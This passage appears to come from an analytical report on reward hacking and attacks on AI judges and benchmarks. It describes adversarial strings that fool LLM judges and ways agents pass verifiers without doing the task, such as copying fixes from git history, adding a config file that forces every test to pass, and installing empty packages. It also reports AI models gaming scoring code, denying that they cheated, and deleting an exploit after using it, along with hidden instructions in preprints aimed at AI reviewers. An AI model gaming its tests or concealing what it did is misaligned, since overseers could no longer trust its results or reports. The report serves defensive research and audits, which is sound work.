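Zheng and colleagues found the prefix using ten instructions from another public dataset, not AlpacaEval's own questions, so keeping those questions secret wouldn't have stopped them. The same method scored 83.0 on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, where the best verified model had 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best had 8.96.

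They also tried two open models as judges, which initially seemed much more robust. The hand-written text scored 2.9% with Llama-3-8B and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B. After a new search against each judge, the scores rose to 95.4% and 95.1%.

Zheng and colleagues tested two defences, and neither worked. The first was to keep the judge's real prompt secret and publish only reworded versions. An attack developed on the reworded versions still scored 92.1% when Llama-3-8B was the judge and used the real prompt. The second was a perplexity filter with the strictest threshold that would pass all of the baseline's answers, but it also passed the hand-written attack.

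In October 2024, Zheng posted *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* under the username xszheng2020 (2024), asking the benchmark's maintainers to list the null model. A maintainer replied that they would not normally accept such an entry but that it had value as a warning. The maintainers added it on 23 October with "(adversarial)" in its name and published the text of the attack. The discussion on that page includes no change to the judge. The label warned readers about this entry but did nothing to stop a different text from fooling the judge.

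Nobody is known to have used this attack to promote a real model. Anyone who reads a few outputs will notice a constant answer. But Zheng and colleagues also added their attack to real answers from GPT-3.5 and got win rates above 90% from open judges. A careful cheat would disguise the added text, and the leaderboard's scores alone wouldn't reveal the cheating.

### Models that cheat without being asked

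An entrant can also cheat without knowing it, because the model may find the exploit by itself. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, which evaluates the abilities of leading AI models, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or interfered with the task's setup without being told to. The models disavowed cheating when asked about it, so METR concluded that they understood what users wanted but didn't act accordingly. Zhong and colleagues cite METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

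SWE-bench gives an agent a real software bug and checks whether the agent's repair passes a set of tests. The agent works in a copy of the project, which could include its git history, the record of every change to the code. Because the bugs are old, the history sometimes contained the official repair. In September 2025, a user reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents had been finding answers in the git history.

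The obvious fix is to delete all history after the bug from the agent's copy of the repository, but this works only if everyone who runs the benchmark does it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later case in which the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4%. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the history. Without those answers the score would be about 61%, although the model might have solved some of those problems without copying.

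An agent can still cheat in other ways after the history is deleted. Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found one that takes nine lines of code. Before grading, SWE-bench restores the official test files but leaves any new files the agent has made. The testing program automatically loads a configuration file with a particular name, so an agent can create a file with that name that changes every result to a pass. This was a demonstration by researchers, unlike the copying by IQuest-Coder-V1, and it doesn't show that any model on the leaderboard had used the method.

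METR could describe its cases because it had looked at what the models did as well as at their scores. Even with a full log, some cheating is hard to see. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to distinguish successful exploits from honest solutions in logs of agents' work. It caught 82% of the exploits at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest solutions. When the team removed the agents' comments and reasoning, leaving only commands and their results, it caught 44%. An agent may also remove evidence itself. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a model that deleted its exploit after using it.

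Planting a known exploit makes it easier to measure how often models cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds a hidden solution and readable tests to each of 89 command-line tasks and records whether the agent uses them. This gives a reliable count for those two exploits but can't detect any others.

### An audit of 1,860 command-line tasks

Bercovich, Segal and several collaborators, including members of the teams behind the hacker-fixer loop, audited five benchmarks that test agents at a command line. They gave three leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) the ordinary task instructions and told them to pass the verifier without doing the task. The models couldn't read the verifier's code.

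After more than 40,000 attempts, 395 tasks looked exploitable, and the team attacked these again with more attempts per task. An attempt counted as an exploit if it passed the verifier and an LLM judge decided that the agent hadn't really done the task. In the second stage, 4,848 attempts passed the verifier, and the judge classed 3,632 of them (75%) as exploits. The team checked by hand the first 49 tasks with a confirmed exploit and found no mistakes. That is reassuring, but even if these tasks had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

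The team has published three different totals.

| Published in 2026 | Tasks audited | Exploitable tasks | Exploitable in Terminal Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 1,860 | 331 (18%) | 14 of 89 |
| June | 1,968 | 323 (16%) | 13 of 89 |
| October | 1,860 | 409 (22%) | 47 of 89 |

The June total of 1,968 counts 108 tasks twice because they appear in more than one benchmark. The rise to 409 exploitable tasks probably comes from a change in how the team counted or classified tasks rather than from new attacks. All three papers report the same 3,632 exploits, and SETA, the largest benchmark, had 238 exploitable tasks in both June and October. The whole increase is in Terminal Bench and related benchmarks. In Terminal Bench 2.0, the share of exploitable tasks is either about 15% or 53%, depending on the count.

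Even the higher figure may be too low, because it depends on which models did the attacking. In their hardening experiment, Zeng and colleagues used several models to attack the original verifiers of 102 Terminal Bench tasks, again without showing the models the code. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models in the audit, beat 37% of the verifiers at least once in three attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 beat 87%. An audit can therefore go out of date even if the benchmark doesn't change.

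A model's willingness to cheat also affects the number of exploits, so a low number may partly reflect reluctance to cheat. In the second stage, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 42% of its attempts, despite instructions not to, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 2%.

### Why one patch per exploit isn't enough

Many tasks could be exploited in several unrelated ways. In one SETA task, the agent has to set up a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process that looked like the display program, or by replacing the command that lists resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. Blocking the empty packages would stop every replay of that attack, but agents could still use the other two.

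Isolating the verifier can't prevent the most common exploits. In 62% of the successful attacks, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. For instance, an agent that was supposed to write a script to diagnose failing disks wrote one that judged each disk by its filename, such as "healthy_ssd". Only about 12% of attacks replaced or altered system programs. Bercovich and colleagues point out that exploits specific to a task are harder to patch than flaws in shared grading code, since each needs its own fix.

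Maintainers have mostly responded case by case. Zhong and colleagues describe the usual sequence as finding an exploit, removing the entry that used it and patching that verifier. Terminal Bench has since gone further, revising 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1 after a community review. Its official repository also now uses an early version of the hacker-fixer loop to look for exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* says version 2.1 has fewer unknown exploits than before, which is plausible, but the number of revised tasks doesn't show how many exploits remain.

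### The Berkeley audit

Wang and colleagues first published their attacks on agent benchmarks in April 2026 and described an automated version, BenchJack, in May. BenchJack has a coding agent read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and build an exploit. The exploit must follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. BenchJack found a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks it examined, and on nine of them the exploit scored nearly 100% without solving any tasks.

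BenchJack's results look much worse than the command-line audit's, even for the same benchmark. BenchJack could exploit nearly every task in Terminal Bench, while the command-line audit found exploits in 13 to 47 of the 89 tasks, depending on the version. This is probably mainly because BenchJack reads the grading code in advance and looks for one flaw that affects every task, whereas the attackers in the other audit had to get past each task's tests without seeing them. A model taking the test normally has much less information than BenchJack, though it could find the same flaw by exploring or learn about it from published reports.

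BenchJack listed 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. The number of fixed flaws is therefore a poor measure of progress, because maintainers could fix dozens that each affect one task and still leave the whole benchmark open to a single exploit.

The team then had a second agent patch each benchmark and ran BenchJack again. The original exploits almost completely stopped working, but the new search found others, and only four of the patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal Bench, most of the problem remained. Wang and colleagues attribute this to basic design choices that a small patch can't undo, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment.

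The repairs continued for three rounds on four better-designed benchmarks. The share of exploitable tasks fell each time, from nearly 100% to below 10%, and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld. This is more encouraging than the fifteen-round experiment on Terminal Bench, where Claude Opus 5 could still beat most verifiers when it had the code. However, BenchJack both guided the repairs and measured their success, so the zeros show only that one attacker found no more exploits. The process also didn't include an honest solver to check that the patched benchmarks still accepted correct work.

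Some organisations stop using a flawed benchmark instead of repairing it. OpenAI stopped evaluating its models on SWE-bench Verified in 2026, after an internal audit found flawed tests in more than half of the sample. Replacing a benchmark removes its known weaknesses, but the new one lacks the repairs made to the old one in response to years of attacks.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Authors have tried to influence AI reviewers as well. In July 2025, the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), mostly in computer science. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, one to three sentences long, told AI systems to write positive reviews or not to mention weaknesses. White text or tiny type hid them from human readers. One author said the instruction was inappropriate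 and the paper would be withdrawn from a conference, while another defended the practice as a way to catch lazy reviewers who use AI.

Researchers didn't provoke these attempts, but nobody knows whether any of them changed a decision. That would require a reviewer to give the paper to an LLM, the LLM to follow the instruction, and the reviewer to submit the result without correcting it. Reviews are often confidential, as are many rejected papers. A search of public preprints also misses papers whose authors removed the instruction before posting or worded it in a way the search didn't cover.

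The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared that month that hiding such instructions was misconduct, even though its reviewers weren't supposed to use LLMs. It compared the practice to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to accept one. The rule increases the penalty for getting caught, but it doesn't make an LLM less likely to follow the instructions.

In 2026 ICML's organisers used the same trick to catch reviewers who used LLMs after agreeing not to. They hid instructions in papers that told any LLM reading them to include particular phrases in its review. The phrases turned up in hundreds of reviews by such reviewers, and ICML rejected nearly 500 papers that those reviewers had submitted. Hidden text could evidently still influence reviewers' LLMs, at least when it asked for something harmless. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many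 other reviewers used an LLM that ignored the instructions, or deleted the phrases from its output. The results also don't show that hidden text could have raised a paper's score.

Conferences that run their own AI reviewers, as AAAI did in 2026, have more control than those that depend on each reviewer's honesty. They could give the model an image of each page instead of the file's text, which would remove white text on a white background. That wouldn't help against visible sentences written to impress an LLM, which are much harder than hidden text to distinguish from the usual self-promotion in academic papers.

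## What attack and defence cost

Rules such as ICML's are meant to deter attackers. A hardened judge can also deter them, even if new attacks still succeed, as long as an attack costs more than the attacker gains from it.

### When an attack is worth making

Suppose an attacker spends F on finding an attack and then uses it n times. Each use succeeds with probability p, and a success is worth V. If the uses themselves cost almost nothing, the attack pays when

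n × p × V > F.

In this invented example, a contestant who fools a judge wins $200. Finding an attack costs $50 and the attack works 60% of the time, so the contestant expects to win $120 and come out $70 ahead. After the organiser patches the judge, a new attack costs $150 to find and works 45% of the time, so the expected winnings of $90 no longer cover the cost of finding it. This contestant now has no reason to attack, even though the defence looks poor by success rate alone, with s(1, 1) in the earlier notation still at 45%.

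The attack becomes profitable again if the contestant can reuse it for free in a second contest with the same judge, because the expected winnings rise to $180. With twenty such contests, the expected profit is $1,650. A single prize of $10,000 would also make the attack profitable, since 45% of that is $4,500. So would a fall in computing prices that halved the cost of the search to $75. The organiser can limit n, the number of contests in which an attack can be reused, by patching the judge soon after each new attack appears, but only if someone notices the attack.

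This cost model doesn't fit a training run well, because the AI being trained produces thousands of answers anyway and nobody pays separately for the search. F is close to zero, so no patch can make attacks possible but unprofitable in the same sense. The outcome depends on whether the trick earns more reward than honest work. A trick that the judge accepts 45% of the time will tend to lose to honest work on problems that the AI solves 80% of the time, and to beat it on problems that the AI solves 10% of the time. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that tricks took hold only on hard questions.

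### Finding a way past a filter by trial and error

For a contestant, F depends partly on how many trial answers the search needs. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out this number for linear spam filters, such as naive Bayes. Their attacker can't see the weight the filter gives each word. The attacker can only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocks. It starts with one blocked spam message and one accepted legitimate message, and tries to get the spam through by changing as few words as possible.

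The attacker begins with the legitimate message and treats it as a version of the spam with many words changed. It undoes these changes one at a time, keeping each reversal if the filter still accepts the message. It also tries replacing two of the remaining changes with a single new one. It stops when neither step helps any more.

Lowd and Meek proved that the resulting message never contains more than twice the minimum number of changes. If an acceptable message had fewer than half as many changes as the attacker's, its most useful change would lower the total by more than the attacker's two least useful changes combined, and the attacker would already have swapped those two for it. The number of test messages grows only as a fixed power of the number of words, so the method stays practical for large vocabularies.

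Evading this kind of filter is much easier than reconstructing it, and the attacker succeeds without learning how the filter works. Lowd and Meek showed that even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

They tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which sets the weights differently. The attacker used one of three word lists: a dictionary of 23,000 words, the 1,000 most common words, or 1,000 random words. Each row of the table summarises 1,000 runs, excluding those that never started.

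| Filter | Attacker's word list | Words changed (median) | Test messages (median) | Test messages (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
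| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

More than half of these runs ended within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. A short word list cut the number of test messages about tenfold and added only a few words to the disguise. Lowd and Meek had set the filters strictly enough to block 10% of legitimate mail.

The table leaves out 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs, in which swapping words between the two starting messages never isolated a single word that changed the verdict. A real spammer could try another pair of messages. The figures in the table probably overstate the effort needed, because Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse and thought that knowledge of spam could considerably reduce the number of test messages.

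### Limiting queries and keeping the judge secret

If a judge graded only 100 answers a day for each account, an attacker who needed 9,000 grades would take about three months, and the organiser could retrain the judge in that time. But Lowd and Meek point out in the poster version of their work that an attacker can send test messages in parallel. With 100 accounts, the same search would take less than a day. The limit therefore has to apply to people or organisations rather than accounts.

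A fee for each submission has a similar effect. At an invented price of a fifth of a cent per verdict, an attacker who paid only the cost of producing the verdicts would spend $18 on 9,000 of them and $522 on 261,000. The real price depends on the judge and the length of the answers. A fee of $1 per submission would raise the smaller bill to $9,000, while an honest entrant who submitted once would pay $1. Publishing only a pass or fail instead of a score would help less, because Lowd and Meek's attacker used only pass-or-fail verdicts.

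Attackers may need far fewer tries against an LLM judge. In Li, Wu and Liu's tests on Llama-3.3-70B, the best ten strings worked on 61.5% of MATH questions, compared with 71% for the best 70. Limiting an attacker to ten tries per question instead of 70 would have made little difference if the attacker already knew which strings were best.

An attacker can often find strings that fool the target by practising on another model, without using the target itself, because many strings work on both. Some strings also carry over from one subject to another. On average, 37% of the strings that Li, Wu and Liu found with one set of questions worked on at least one other set, and 10% worked on all four.

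They also tried strings found with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores answers from 1 to 5. They report that 81% of bad answers scored 4 or more with the strings, compared with 38% without. The 81% is doubtful because it may count strings rather than answers. It averages six rates, one for each string length, and each rate equals 20 divided by the number of strings tested at that length. The result suggests that attacks can transfer from a small model to a large one, but it doesn't show how often.

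Secrecy still makes a search harder, as it did for Opus 5 when it couldn't read the verifier's code. It works best when no similar grader is public and the grader changes often enough to make what attackers know about it outdated. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter would be of any use after the filter is retrained. A developer can't limit queries in a training run, since the judge has to grade every answer. Each of Li, Wu and Liu's short runs involved 8,000 verdicts, nearly as many as the smallest median in the table.

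### The economics of spam

Spam can be profitable even though very few messages lead to a purchase. In the spring of 2008, researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to point to harmless copies of the advertised sites. About 348 million of these messages advertised an online pharmacy. They led to 28 attempted purchases worth $2,732 in total, or about one purchase for every 12 million messages.

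Hiring someone to send that many messages would have cost more than $25,000 at the prices spammers advertised at the time. The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves at a much lower cost. They intercepted only about 1.5% of Storm's activity, and estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign took in roughly $7,000 a day. When messages cost so little, a spammer can make up for a filter that stops half of them by sending twice as many.

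Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised for took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. Email stayed usable, but spam cost these firms and consumers about a hundred times what the attackers earned. According to Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, these costs include wasted time, important messages lost in junk folders and more than five times the server capacity that email would otherwise need.

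Rao and Reiley therefore wanted to make spamming more expensive as well as harder. In a passage quoted in *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*, they argue that intervening in payment processing could make many campaigns unprofitable at the going rate of $20 to $50 per million messages.

### Why pressure on the banks worked

Savage (2013) describes Click Trajectories, a project that looked for the resource spammers would find hardest to replace. The researchers bought medicines, replica goods and software from sites advertised in spam and traced everything the sellers relied on. Thousands of companies offered web hosting, and a domain name could cost less than a dollar. But just three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the advertised goods. A seller who lost a merchant account needed days or weeks to open another, and few banks would knowingly take such customers.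 The researchers kept buying for another four months, during which many sellers switched banks, but only one of the banks was new to the study.

The sellers also had little profit to spare. Savage gives figures for a spam-advertised business in which direct costs took 70.8% of revenue and indirect costs 12.8%, leaving a profit of 16.3%. If total costs had risen by about a fifth, the business would have made no profit.

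Card companies could already act against these sellers because, as Krebs on Security (2012) explains, banks' contracts with Visa and MasterCard forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. After a complaint, a bank that neither disputes it nor stops the sales faces escalating fines. Brand owners and researchers made test purchases to identify the banks, then complained. According to Slashdot's *Visa and MasterCard Take Fight To Scammers*, which quotes Krebs, 12 banks had processed most of the purchases, and the merchant accounts typically closed within a month of a complaint.

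The sellers adapted to this as well. McCoy (2016) describes how rogue payment processors built systems to recognise and refuse investigators' test purchases, partly by sharing blacklists of suspected investigators. But a seller can lose customers by adapting. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked records of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. When researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS switched to Bitcoin, but most customers who had used ordinary payment methods didn't switch with it.

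Better detection alone can lose its effect much faster. In one project, researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers and helped Twitter detect others like them. Twitter had already suspended 90% of the accounts that the researchers bought immediately afterwards. Two weeks later the figure was 50%, and the sellers hadn't changed their prices. Within days, sellers could change how they registered accounts, whereas a pharmacy couldn't quickly find another way to accept credit cards.

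### What could take the place of the banks

The nearest equivalent for a public leaderboard is the official listing. A company can produce any number of answers, but it has only one name, and its score is worth little if the organisers refuse to publish it. For a conference, the scarce resource is the author's right to submit. Organisers who find cheating afterwards can take these away, which adds a cost to the model. If the chance of discovery is d and the penalty is worth L, the attack pays only when

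n × p × V > F + d × L.

In the example with twenty contests, the contestant expected a profit of $1,650. A 20% chance of a ban that costs the contestant $10,000 reduces that by $2,000, so the attack no longer pays even though the judge is just as easy to fool. The organisers need an independent way to detect cheating, such as reading a random sample of answers or rerunning the entry themselves. They also need to avoid false accusations, which would cost an honest entrant the same $10,000.

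Entrants might adapt as the payment processors did, by behaving well whenever they recognise an audit. This would be harder if audits looked like ordinary evaluations. Customers who use the scores can also reduce V by testing models on their own tasks before buying, which makes a high place on a leaderboard worth less to a cheat.

A model in training has no bank account or reputation to lose. The developer can test the finished model with a more expensive grader and discard it if it has learned to cheat, but that doesn't change the rewards during training. The closest equivalent to closing a merchant account is removing the tasks on which cheating increases the reward.

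### What AI attacks and defences cost

The table below lists costs reported in two studies. The A100 and H100 are Nvidia data-centre GPUs, which are graphics processors used to run AI models.

| Activity | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Finding strings that fool one judge on one dataset | 30–40 minutes on one A100 |
| The same search for six judges and four datasets | 12–16 GPU-hours |
| Training a small model against a judge | Four H100s for about 3 hours |
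| One repair to a Terminal Bench verifier | $0.24 per task |
| Up to 15 rounds of repair, Terminal Bench | $1.45 per task |
| Up to 15 rounds of repair, SETA | $1.65 per task |
| Up to 15 rounds of repair, KernelBench | $4.42 per task |

The first three rows come from Li, Wu and Liu. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, a search for strings that fool a judge would cost little more than a dollar. The training figure is for one version of the judge, and it isn't clear whether it covers a single run or all ten. Either way, checking a judge with a training run takes much more computing than the search.

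The other rows come from Zeng and colleagues. They cover payments for the models that attacked, repaired and tested the verifiers. They exclude some of the reviewing and judging, all of the preparation, and the GPUs that ran the KernelBench tasks. Even if the true cost were several times higher, hardening a few hundred tasks would be cheap compared with a large training run.

Spending more on defence brought diminishing returns on Terminal Bench. One checked repair cost 24 cents per task and lowered Opus 5's success rate, when it could read the code, by 12.8 percentage points. The full loop cost another $1.21 per task and lowered the rate by a further 20.2 points, about a third as much per dollar as the single repair.

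Zeng and colleagues don't report what Opus 5's attacks cost, so their figures can't show which side spent more. The number of attempts per success is a rough substitute. Without the code, Opus 5 needed 1.4 attempts per success against the original Terminal Bench verifiers, 3.3 after isolation and 8.3 after the full loop. With the code, the number rose only from 1.0 to 1.6. If an attempt costs a dollar, paying about $8 per success would deter someone cheating for fun but not a company that wants the top place on a leaderboard. These averages also don't show the tasks on which Opus 5 never succeeded.

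Attack took less computing power than defence in the few direct comparisons. In the Go experiment, training the attackers took only a fraction of the computing power used to train the program they attacked. But the program's developers trained it to play well in general, while the attackers needed only one way to win.

Larger judges generally did better in Kirchner and colleagues' games, up to a point, but not in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Li, Wu and Liu left for later work how well attacks transfer between different sizes of the same model. Testing this would show whether attackers can keep practising on smaller, cheaper models as judges grow.

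### Honest work as part of the bill

Zeng and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate when hardening does more good than harm. Between isolation and the end of the loop on Terminal Bench, the success rate of Opus 5's attacks without the code fell by 18.0 points, and the pass rate of its honest attempts fell by 3.2 points. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 attempts were cheats, hardening would stop 9 of them and reject about 30 more honest solutions. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, hardening does more good than harm only when more than about 15% of attempts are cheats. If accepting a cheat does ten times as much harm as rejecting an honest solution, the threshold is about 2%.

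The 3.2-point difference is only 10 of 306 attempts and could be due to chance. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the honest pass rate rose slightly. The calculation still shows why a defender should know how common cheating is before adopting a stricter grader, which can cost money or reject honest work.

Skipping the checks on patches would raise the 15% threshold to about 50%, because the verifiers would reject many more honest solutions. It also wouldn't save money, since Zeng and colleagues spent $2.08 per task on the loop without checks and $1.45 on the normal one. Leaving out only the fresh solver lowered the cost to $0.80 per task, so the higher cost without any checks may have come from the loop running for more rounds when nothing rejected its patches.

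### Does the attacker always have the advantage?

In the string tests on Llama-3.3-70B, nearly every question had at least one string that worked. This seems to support the common argument that attackers must eventually win, because they need only one weak point while defenders have to protect them all.

The argument leaves out the cost of finding the weak point. In an invented example, a judge has 100 weak points, all equally hard to find, and finding the last one would cost $1,000. When M remain, finding any one of them costs about $1,000/M, which is $10 at the start, $20 after 50 repairs and $100 after 90. If an attack can be used only once and is worth $90 on average, as in the first example after the patch, attackers will give up when 11 weak points remain, so the defender doesn't have to find those 11.

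A defender who patches one weak point at a time will see little benefit for a long while. The effort needed for an attack rises much faster when repairs remove a whole class of attacks, for example by taking away access to the tests. If each repair creates a new weak point, that effort never rises and the contest doesn't converge.

Each successful repair also makes every attacker search again, while the defender has to make it only once. Attackers can share the work of searching by publishing what they find. In the working-paper version of *The Economics of Spam*, Reiley and Rao note that economies of scale in spam prevention helped concentrate email among a few large providers. The same could happen with judges. One widely used judge would be cheaper to defend than a hundred separate ones, but an attack on it could be reused wherever that judge is used, which raises n.

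Spammers needed more than one weak point to make money. A message had to get past the filter, a reader had to click, a website had to stay up and a bank had to take the payment, and a failure at any of these steps could ruin the business. Contestants who want money or prestige from a false score also depend on several steps. They have to fool the judge, avoid suspicion from people who read the answers, and keep the result long enough to benefit from it. Organisers can therefore target the step that is easiest to block, which may be one that doesn't involve the judge.

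The argument is strongest for training runs, where the judge is often the only defence. Forcing a fresh search also achieves less there, for two reasons. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, a new trick soon replaced the blocked one, and the developer pays for the extra training steps.
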